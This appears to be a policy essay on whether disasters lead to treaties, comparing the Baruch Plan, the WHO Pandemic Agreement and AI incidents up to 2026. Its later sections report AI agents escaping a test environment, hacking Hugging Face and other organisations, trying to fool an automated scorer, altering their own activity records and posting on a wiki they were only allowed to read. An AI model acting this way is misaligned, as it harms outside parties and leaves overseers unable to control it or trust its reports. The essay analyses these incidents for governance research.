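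Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that banned making and using atomic weapons and required countries to destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. A committee would study how to check compliance, and the veto would stay.

In July the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll to test their effect on ships. Wu thinks the tests may have made American promises to give up the bomb less believable. But the tests cannot explain the Soviet position, because Gromyko had made his counter-proposal twelve days before the first explosion. Also in July, Congress passed a law that forbade sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy until international safeguards existed. Gromyko told the commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals as a whole or in part.

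In October the commission's scientists reported that they saw no technical reason why control should be impossible. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members approved a report based mainly on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto any action on the report in the Security Council. Baruch resigned after the vote.

In May 1948 the commission reported that it had reached an impasse, and that summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving its work. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in the autumn by 40 votes to 6, but its resolution was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the commission's work in November.

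### Inspection first or disarmament first

The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to eliminate atomic weapons under some kind of international control, but the Americans wanted working controls before they gave up any bombs, while the Soviets wanted a ban first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to pressure other countries.

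| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the Authority and survey uranium deposits | Ban atomic weapons |
| Destruction of American bombs | Once controls worked, with no date | Within three months |
| Start of international controls | In stages, from the beginning | After the ban |
| Main risk during the transition | To the Soviet Union | To the United States |

Under Baruch's plan, foreigners would have searched the Soviet Union for uranium early on and might have learned much else about its industry and defences. The United States could have kept making bombs in the meantime. American diplomats promised to destroy them once safeguards were good enough to protect everyone, but never specified which safeguards or when. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure nobody else could arm. Zaidi and Dafoe describe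 the early survey as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process halfway through after giving up very little.

Soviet officials could learn this from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the State Department had published in March. The report reassured Americans that all the working plants would be in the United States during the transition, so the country would be ahead if the system broke down.

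Gromyko's proposal to ban the bomb before agreeing on controls would have put the risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. The US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces. Bush argued that giving up the atomic monopoly in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. Soviet diplomats also acknowledged that a ban would not guarantee a second agreement on controls.

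Rivals can sometimes reduce this kind of risk by taking turns to make small concessions, but these concessions were hard to divide. If the United States had ten bombs and destroyed two at each of five stages, it would still have two after the fourth stage, and the Soviet Union would have none. But a thorough survey could reveal most Soviet secrets at the first stage, and the Soviet Union could not make them secret again if the United States then stopped disarming. American scientists would also still know how to build a bomb after the last one was destroyed.

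### Why no agreement followed

The best-supported explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the United States offered. The Soviet Union already had a small research programme, and two weeks after Hiroshima Stalin set up a special committee to run a much larger one. He did this ten months before Baruch's speech, so flaws in the Baruch Plan cannot have caused the expansion. The bombings strengthened Stalin's determination and led Britain to restart its own project.

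The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. Gromyko was remembering a policy he had defended, but there is also evidence from the time. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes this as one of the few recorded private exchanges in the talks.

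The Soviet position shifted a little in the six months after Baruch's speech, although the same history claims that neither side showed any willingness to change. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and in 1947 Soviet diplomats accepted periodic inspections of declared facilities. They still offered almost nothing on secret facilities, which were the main worry. One of their scientific advisers had recommended a more active approach because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether, so the change may have been mostly for appearances.

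The American monopoly gave the United States something to offer, but it also made agreement harder. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years, and Wu thinks this encouraged the government to believe it could get control on its own terms. Stalin had reason to distrust the American plan, which would have stopped everyone else from building bombs while the United States kept its own for an unspecified period. To Moscow, this looked like an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

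US-Soviet relations were getting worse anyway. In February and March 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Soviet troops missed a deadline to leave Iran, and Churchill gave his "iron curtain" speech. In September 1945, Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, had suggested approaching the Soviet Union directly and early. The US government consulted Britain and Canada first, which may have looked to the Soviets like a conspiracy. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb before Stimson made his proposal.

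Baruch's changes were probably the least important reason the plan failed. His opposition to the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse and gained the United States little, since the only serious punishment for a nuclear power would have been war. But the original Acheson–Lilienthal plan would also have let foreigners own mines and run factories on Soviet territory. A milder speech might have kept the talks friendlier, but it would not have settled who would disarm first.

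Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They add that by mid-1946 the Americans had lost hope and, like the Soviets, were negotiating for propaganda. That seems right, although historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

Hiroshima shows that even an enormous shock with a clear cause may not be enough to produce a treaty, though a single case cannot show that shocks rarely do. The case is also a problem for people who stress preparation, because the UN provided a forum within months and the consultants wrote a detailed plan soon afterwards. The plan would have solved the technical problem as they understood it, but at least one of the two governments whose consent it needed did not want the result.

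### What came twelve and twenty-three years later

Governments set up the IAEA in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. It was far weaker than the Authority Oppenheimer had imagined. It checked that countries did not use its help for weapons, but it did not own the world's uranium. *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), an essay that looks for lessons for AI, suggests that partial, targeted measures like these may be much more feasible than a single powerful authority.

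The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, five years after the ban on most nuclear tests. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep theirs, and promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty avoided the quarrel of 1946 because it did not require any country to give up its weapons before it trusted the inspectors. By then the Soviet Union also benefited from stopping other countries from getting the bomb.

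Hiroshima had some influence on both agreements, since it was the main reason people knew what they were trying to prevent. But in the meantime the United States and the Soviet Union had built thousands of warheads, and Britain, France and China had tested bombs too.

### A weapon that worked

People who still think a catastrophe would lead to an AI treaty can fairly reply that Hiroshima was a deliberate attack, not an accident. The United States used a new weapon, the weapon worked, and Japan announced its surrender six days after the second bomb. Historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, because the Soviet Union had also just declared war on Japan, but many people at the time believed the bombs had ended the war. Governments therefore learned that the bomb was both terrible and worth having.

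In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago who had worked on the bomb, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate it in an uninhabited place in front of foreign observers. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make an agreement on control harder to reach. An arms race did follow, but a demonstration might have led to one too, since Stalin's spies had already told him about the project.

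The reaction in the United States also fits this reply. Many Americans saw the bomb as a substitute for a large army, which made it easier to bring the troops home. As the army shrank, the country depended more on the bomb, and giving it up became harder. An accident like Chernobyl does not create this kind of dependence, because it gives nobody an advantage.

The reply saves the missing-catastrophe view only by narrowing it. The claim is now that a disaster would lead to limits if it made the technology look dangerous without making it look useful, rather than if it were large enough. This is more plausible, and it can be tested if people classify a disaster before they know how governments responded. It also means that the number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a treaty will follow.

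### AI incidents with the same feature

An AI incident would resemble Hiroshima if a state used AI deliberately and achieved its aim. Examples would be a cyberattack that shut down an enemy's power grid during a war, a swarm of autonomous drones that won a battle, or an AI system that found a rival's missile submarines. Other governments might condemn such a use of AI but would probably also rush to catch up, as the United States did after Sputnik.

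An incident would differ most from Hiroshima if a system harmed the country that built it and nobody gained anything. A model that escaped its developer's control and damaged hospitals at home would be a warning without an obvious military use. But even an accident can reveal a useful ability. Garton Ash notes that in 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out of their test environments and hacked into outside systems. The companies did not want this, but an intelligence agency might well want agents that can do it on command.

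A terrorist attack with an AI-designed biological weapon is harder to classify. It would be deliberate and might succeed, but it would mainly show how useful AI is to people whom both the United States and China want to stop. The two governments could respond as the nuclear powers did in 1968, by keeping the technology from others without giving it up themselves.

It may take a while to find out whether an incident was an accident or an attack. Garton Ash quotes Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, who expected a very significant event affecting critical infrastructure within four to six months. If the power failed and nobody knew why, one government might think it was a dangerous accident and another might think it was a successful attack, and they would draw opposite conclusions about whether to accept limits.

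The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that it is misdirecting AI policy. States controlled the early atomic industry, while companies build most AI, and a uranium mine is easier to find than a copy of a program. But the dispute over which side must act first could easily return. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, includes a warning that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. An agreement that opened Chinese data centres to inspectors now in return for American limits later would have the same weakness as the Baruch Plan.

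## What COVID-19 shows about treaties after a catastrophe

COVID-19 gave no government a weapon it wanted to keep, so the main excuse for what happened after Hiroshima does not apply. It also reached every part of the world, whereas the atomic bombs hit two cities in one defeated country. Governments adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the first reported cases. As of early December 2026, it binds no country, because countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex they have been arguing about since July 2025.

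COVID-19 killed millions of people. Governments reported 7.0 million deaths from the disease between 2020 and 2023, according to *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) from the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. WHO estimates that 22.1 million more people died in those years than earlier trends would have predicted. These excess deaths include people whose infection nobody recorded, and people who died of something else because hospitals were overwhelmed. In 2021, the worst year, deaths were 17.9% above the expected number. Such estimates are uncertain, and WHO's earlier figure of 14.9 million for 2020 and 2021 had a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million, according to PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). But even the reported deaths are hundreds of times Herger's threshold for an AI disaster, which is thousands of deaths.

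### SARS and the 2005 regulations

A much smaller outbreak had already led to binding rules. SARS, a disease related to COVID-19, spread from southern China to nearly 30 countries in 2003 and killed fewer than 800 people. Chinese officials at first concealed how bad the outbreak was. The Option Space credits international cooperation with containing the virus within four months.

At the time, the International Health Regulations, the main legal rules on the spread of disease, required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In May 2005 WHO's members adopted a much broader version. A government must now tell WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international health emergency, whatever the disease. WHO may also act on information from other sources, so a government can no longer keep WHO from taking up an outbreak by not reporting it.

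SARS was only part of the reason for the 2005 regulations, because the members had asked for a revision in 1995, eight years before the outbreak. As with the Chernobyl conventions, a shock sped up work that had already begun, and the resulting rules were mostly about warning other countries. The Option Space doesn't count the regulations as a new treaty, since they revised existing rules, but they do create legal duties.

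COVID-19 caused roughly 9,000 times as many reported deaths as SARS and has still not produced a new treaty in force. Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa from 2014 to 2016 and led to complaints that WHO had declared an emergency too late, but it did not lead to a new binding agreement. In these three cases, the number of deaths had little relation to what governments agreed to afterwards.

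### From the leaders' call to the vote

On 30 March 2021 the president of the European Council, WHO's director-general and two dozen other leaders called for a pandemic treaty. Michel and Ghebreyesus (2021), in *COVID-19 shows why united action is needed*, described the pandemic as the biggest challenge since the 1940s, when leaders built the multilateral system after two world wars. Heads of government were thus making an argument close to the missing-catastrophe view. The signatories included the leaders of Britain, France, Germany, Indonesia and South Africa, but not those of China, the United States or Russia, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Leaders Unite In Calling For New Pandemic Treaty*.

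At a special session of their assembly on 1 December 2021, WHO's members agreed by consensus to start negotiations. It was only the second such session since WHO's founding (UN News, 2021). The mandate was for a "convention, agreement or other international instrument" (WHO, 2025), so members could agree to negotiate without agreeing on how binding the result would be.

A week before the meeting, South Africa had reported the Omicron variant, and many countries had responded by banning flights from southern Africa. Delegates were about to discuss how to get governments to report outbreaks quickly, and South Africa had just suffered for doing so.

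The negotiators were supposed to finish by May 2024, but the draft WHO circulated on 24 May marked only some passages as agreed and noted that there was no consensus on the whole. Members gave them up to another year, and the negotiators settled on a text on 16 April 2025. One of the last obstacles was the transfer of technology to poorer countries, according to Think Global Health's *Negotiators Finalize Terms*. The final text calls for transfers "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken, so a company can keep its methods to itself.

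On 19 May 2025 a committee of the assembly approved the agreement by 124 votes to none. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists 11 abstentions, including Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy, Poland and the Netherlands, and reports that some of the 11 were concerned about sovereignty. The United States did not take part in the vote. The full assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

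### What the agreement requires and leaves out

Under the full text, which "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces in part, members must strengthen their health systems, plan for pandemics and report on their progress. Their plans must cover early detection, laboratory safety and the spread of disease from animals to people. Governments that pay for medical research must also have policies on attaching conditions that help poorer countries get the resulting products.

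Most of these duties have qualifications such as "as appropriate" or "subject to the availability of resources". The rules on sharing vaccines are especially weak. During a pandemic, a government must "consider" setting aside some of what it buys for countries in need, and it "should avoid" stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed its own expected needs. A government could comply with both and still buy most of the early supply.

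The most concrete obligation falls on drug companies. Participating companies would sign contracts giving WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic. They would donate at least 10% of production and sell the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would aim to provide 10 million, at least 5 million of them free. The 20% target is much less than developing countries' share of the world's population, which is over 80%, although some of these countries make vaccines themselves. The rule cannot operate yet because the unfinished annex has to define which manufacturers count as participants.

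The Pandemic Agreement has no penalties or inspections, and it gives outsiders no right to investigate an outbreak or enter a laboratory. A future body will review how members carry out the agreement, but that body must be "non-punitive" and can only make recommendations. Disputes go to arbitration only if the countries involved agree in writing. The agreement does not require countries to stop any particular kind of dangerous research, such as experiments that make a virus spread more easily. A red-lines treaty for AI would need both prohibitions and verification, so even a fully working Pandemic Agreement would be a limited precedent for one.

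### The annex on pathogens and vaccines

The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return they would get a share of the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies developed from them. The agreement sets up this system in principle, but Article 31 allows countries to sign it only after the assembly has adopted the annex.

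This condition protects developing countries. According to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, they feared handing over pathogens and then being unable to get the vaccines, as had happened early in the pandemic. A country has the most bargaining power before it shares a sample, because anyone can copy the genetic sequence once it is published. If rich countries could bring the rest of the agreement into force first, they would have less reason to settle what they owe in return. As with the Baruch Plan, the dispute is partly about who must act first.

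In 2007 Indonesia stopped routinely sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because it expected foreign companies to use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a system for sharing pandemic flu viruses and vaccines. They had a working model for one disease before COVID-19 but had not extended it to others.

The main dispute in 2026 is over when a company's obligations begin. Buder (2026) explains in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts in December 2025 that would tie access to enforceable duties from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that imposing the full duties at the earliest stage of research would slow science and burden small companies, and might encourage researchers to get their data elsewhere.

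African countries want governments to keep control of samples and raw data in national or regional institutions, and to require users to accept binding terms before getting access. The EU would keep existing laboratories and databases and connect them through common rules. Both proposals include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO and a permanent identifier for each sample to make its use traceable.

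The EU's position is strongest where sequences are already public, since a contract gives little leverage over data that a company can download for free. Pakistan's delegate replied that being available somewhere is not the same as "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). But traceability helps poorer countries only if the companies that matter choose to use the system.

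The assembly was supposed to adopt the annex in May 2026, but extended the talks by a year. The ninth round ended on 13 November without an agreement. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March, and hope to finish in time for the assembly in May 2027.

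No country has ratified the agreement because none can sign it yet. Greenup and Morich (2025) point out in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* that once the annex is adopted, the agreement will need 60 ratifications, which could take years. WHO's tobacco treaty needed only 40 and took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. If the assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and ratification also takes 21 months, the Pandemic Agreement will take effect in early 2029, nine years after the pandemic began.

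### The faster route through the health regulations

On 1 June 2024, days after the treaty negotiators missed their deadline, WHO's members adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations. The amendments, which took effect in September 2025, created a mechanism to coordinate funding, a committee to help countries carry out the rules, and a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency". The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) calls the improvements significant, particularly for detecting threats early and getting medical products to countries that need them.

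| | Pandemic Agreement | 2024 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | May 2025 | June 2024 |
| How a country becomes bound | It ratifies | It does not reject them in time |
| In force | No | Since September 2025 |
| United States | Left the talks in 2025 | Rejected them in July 2025 |

The amendments took effect sooner mainly because WHO's constitution binds governments to new health regulations unless they reject them, whereas a treaty binds only the governments that accept it. Suppose 60 of WHO's 194 members accept a set of rules, 20 reject them, and the other 114 are too busy to respond. A treaty would bind only the 60 that accepted, while regulations would also bind the 114 that didn't respond, for a total of 174.

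This helps most when public attention has faded, because supporters don't need every parliament to find time for a vote. It does not help against a determined opponent. The United States at first preferred amending the regulations to writing a new treaty, but under a new president it rejected the amendments too, citing its sovereignty. The method also works only if governments have already given an international body this power. They gave it to WHO in the 1940s, but no comparable body exists for AI.

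### Why a shared disaster did not lead to shared terms

Rich countries got vaccines first, even though the virus reached almost everyone. COVAX, the international programme to supply vaccines fairly, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022. Rich governments had bought much of the early supply. India, which COVAX relied on heavily, stopped exporting vaccines in spring 2021 as its own epidemic worsened. The Option Space attributes the unequal supply to governments' incentives to put their own people first, rather than to confusion about the problem.

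Governments therefore drew different lessons from the same disaster. Those that had waited for vaccines wanted guaranteed access next time, while those with large drug companies wanted to protect research and stay free to help their own citizens. The uncertainty about future effects that Young thought would help negotiators is mostly missing here, because governments know where most of the vaccine factories are, even though they don't know where the next pandemic will start.

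The response to the pandemic also created opposition to a treaty. Millions of people had lived through lockdowns and vaccine mandates, and some politicians claimed that the agreement would let WHO impose them. Negotiators responded with Article 22, which denies WHO any authority to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans. The 1986 conventions that followed Chernobyl met less opposition of this kind because they placed few demands on ordinary people.

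COVID-19 persuaded other leaders to ask for a pandemic treaty, but it also gave the United States a stated reason to leave WHO, where the treaty was being negotiated. President Trump first gave notice in July 2020, accusing the agency of mishandling the outbreak and deferring to China. President Biden reversed the decision, but Trump gave notice again on his first day back in office in January 2025 and repeated the complaint about COVID-19. BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* reported that American negotiators then left the treaty talks.

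The origin of the virus is still disputed. WHO published the report of a joint study with Chinese scientists on the same day as the leaders' call in March 2021, and its director-general said that more investigation was needed. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group found that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided information the group had requested. The cause affects the remedy, since infected animals would suggest stricter rules for wildlife markets and a laboratory accident would suggest inspections. The agreement includes modest steps on both animals and laboratories but does not settle the cause.

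Attention also faded. WHO declared the global emergency over in May 2023, a year before the treaty's original deadline. By 2025 rich countries were cutting their aid budgets, according to *Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest*. Health Policy Watch reported in *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that one of the agreement's architects warned in September 2026 that delays could endanger the process.

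The quarrel over vaccines is the best-supported of these explanations, because it is the one still blocking the annex. The American withdrawal cannot explain why negotiators missed the May 2024 deadline, since Biden's diplomats were still taking part then. The dispute over origins worsened relations between the United States and China, but it is less clear that it delayed the text. Fading attention made concessions less urgent, but poorer countries had reason to distrust the exchange before that, as Indonesia had shown in 2007.

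### The argument that four years was fast

The Pandemic Agreement may also support the missing-catastrophe view. Governments adopted it just over four years after a public appeal for a treaty, and less than three and a half years after deciding to negotiate. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, by comparison, took nine years to negotiate. The Pandemic Agreement has 35 articles on subjects as different as animal health, research, factories and finance, and almost every country had a say in it. Ebola had not led to such a treaty, so governments seem unlikely to have negotiated one in the early 2020s without COVID-19.

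This argument is strong on how the subject reached the agenda but weaker on the bargaining, because negotiators met the 2025 deadline by leaving the part they found hardest to a later annex. If they meet the current target for the annex, the talks will have lasted almost five and a half years.

WHO's only earlier agreement of this type, its tobacco treaty, did not follow a sudden disaster. Smoking had been killing millions of people every year. The World Health Assembly decided to negotiate in May 1999 and adopted the treaty in May 2003. COVID-19 created demand for a pandemic treaty within months, but countries have taken longer to agree on its terms than they did for tobacco.

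## Which AI incidents up to 2026 could count as a focusing event?

Nobody has shown that any AI incident up to early December 2026 met Herger's threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of euros in costs. Chatham House counts the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2007–08 among the shocks that changed international rules, and no AI incident has been comparable to either. But an event can meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event just by revealing that greater harm is possible, so a much smaller incident might qualify.

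The definition is strict in other ways. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), co-written by Birkland, applied it to COVID-19 and concluded that the pandemic did not fit, because it built up over weeks, experts had expected something like it, and it was not confined to one area. The pandemic still received a great deal of attention in the news and in Congress. An AI incident that doesn't meet the definition could therefore matter too, though probably as one more piece of accumulating evidence.

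Of the five conditions for an agreement, clear attribution and cross-border harm are the most useful for comparing incidents, because the other three depend mostly on governments and institutions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some of the safeguards that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. Both ran as agents, meaning programs that act on a computer by themselves. Without being told to, many of these agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

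According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI checked its own models because of an internal alert on 19 July. It found the evidence on 20 July and admitted responsibility the next day.

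In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been trying to obtain the answers to the test. After a longer investigation, OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, alongside one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR and Redwood found instead that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents spent most of their effort trying to convince the automated scoring system that they had solved the problems properly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some also altered the records of their own activity.

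The attack was also much larger than it had seemed. People had thought one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In a 91-page report five weeks after the first headlines, METR counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

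The known damage was small, and nobody was hurt. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that the agents had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. OpenAI later said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

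#### How well it fits the criteria

The incident meets most of Birkland's criteria. It was the first publicly known case of its kind, and it revealed the potential for much greater harm than it caused. OpenAI disclosed it publicly a day after finding the evidence, which left little time for anyone to resolve it privately.

The Hugging Face attack was less surprising inside the industry. Helen Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that AI developers had long expected something like it. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during tests. But the attack caught OpenAI unprepared, so it was sudden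 in Birkland's sense.

The harm was concentrated, as Birkland's definition requires, but the victim, Hugging Face, was itself an AI company. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its cooperation and called for broad access to AI so that everyone could defend themselves. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay that collects online reactions, points out that this position suits a company whose business benefits from freely available models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI was lucky the attack had not hit ordinary people. Because it had not, there was no group of injured people to campaign for stricter rules.

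The agents were quickly traced to OpenAI, and nobody disputes that. It is harder to say which of OpenAI's decisions were at fault. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident. Little of the harm crossed borders, because OpenAI's models mainly harmed Hugging Face, another American company, based in New York.

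#### Below the legal thresholds

The incident also fell short of much lower thresholds than Herger's. California's SB 53, then in force, requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the law's four categories require actual harm. The most demanding requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the hack met every part of that test.

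A California official told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027 use the same definition. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU's AI Act probably did not require a report either, because the test took place before any release. The public learned of the incident because two companies chose to disclose it, and a similar one could have stayed secret.

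### Warning shot or ordinary control failure

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Hobbhahn supported this reading in an interview with Booth (2026) for *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, asking what people should expect from much more powerful models if a developer cannot contain one at this level. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that such tests had been normal for years, but that the models had now become capable enough for a failed test to damage real systems.

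Others saw a badly run experiment. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted in Muncaster's *Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (2026), said that people had designed the test, lowered the safeguards and kept going after the warning signs appeared. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed off, whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect important systems from the internet. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said the agents had cheated to do what OpenAI asked, and denied that they had run amok.

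Woodward's description is only partly right. Hobbhahn replied that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Hobbhahn called the behaviour rogue because nobody intended it, and did not suggest that the models had malicious goals of their own. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, went further than Woodward and argued that the agents had not really cheated or hacked, but had followed a logical path that OpenAI failed to block. That argument is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that agents altered their own records.

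Some people who worry about AI also warned against reading too much into the incident. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, quoted in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, objected to the claim that it proved current alignment training (meant to make models behave as their developers intend) does not work. He suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models involved this training, though he was not sure that it would have helped. *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things but objected to a popular retelling that described the agents as secret AI civilisations.

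People also disagreed about whether the small amount of harm was reassuring. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for finding it so, and compares this to learning that you have cancer and taking comfort from a mild cough. The comparison is fair in that one mild case cannot show how bad later ones will be. But doctors know from millions of patients that cancer gets worse, while the belief that attacks by AI agents will get worse is based on how quickly the models are improving, without a record of earlier attacks.

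DeLeo and colleagues note that describing a disaster as unforeseeable also shifts the blame from human error to chance. OpenAI therefore had something to gain from presenting its poor security as a warning to the world. It may still have been sincere, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused training, which would be expensive to do just for publicity.

The two readings are compatible, since Chernobyl was both a warning and a failure of ordinary safety practice, but they suggest different remedies. If OpenAI isolated its test badly, the remedy is better isolation, which a single government can require. An international agreement becomes more relevant if capable models can also escape from well-designed environments, or if careless developers in one country endanger people in another. The July incident is strong evidence that OpenAI's precautions were poor, but it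 only weakly supports the claim that good ones would have failed.

### The incidents that came to light afterwards

More cases soon followed. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists three organisations that Anthropic's models hacked during tests, one that Meta's model hacked and three that Google's did. The startup Irregular ran the tests for all three developers. The number of cases is therefore weaker evidence about AI, because they may partly reflect how Irregular set up its tests.

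Two other incidents involved OpenAI and crossed borders. In May, its agents took over an old German programming wiki that they were only permitted to read and made more than 18,000 posts, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website with statistics on health spending, but reached no personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The company had also said nothing publicly about the wiki incident until Reuters reported it, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).

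Unlike the Hugging Face incident, the Australian case had a foreign government as its victim, but it caused almost no harm. Because of the delays, OpenAI knew about both incidents well before the public did. Each new disclosure also made such incidents look less rare.

A series of small incidents may still have more influence than any one of them. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that policy windows tend to open as experience with a problem accumulates, rather than after a single event. The alarm about AI in September 2026 fits this pattern. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* attributes the shift in public opinion to the Hugging Face attack, a report on biological weapons, and a gradual build-up of warnings and personal experience with AI.

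### ChatGPT and the deaths linked to chatbots

The first widely felt AI shock of the decade was OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By one common estimate, it had 100 million users within two months. Few people had expected the release, and officials and the public discovered the chatbot at the same time because anyone could try it online. It helped bring about the first international summit on AI safety a year later, which ended in a non-binding declaration.

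But the release itself harmed nobody, and people disagreed about what danger it revealed. Most users found the tool useful. It was closer to Sputnik than to Chernobyl, because it demonstrated an ability that rival companies and governments then wanted for themselves.

Deaths linked to chatbots have identifiable victims, and bereaved parents have been effective campaigners. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Other families have brought similar cases.

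The deaths linked to chatbots were not sudden public events, and their cause is unclear. They happened one at a time, in private, and the public usually heard of them months later through a lawsuit. As with road accidents, no single death changes the whole debate. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the Californian's death, and a court can rarely be certain what would have happened without the chatbot.

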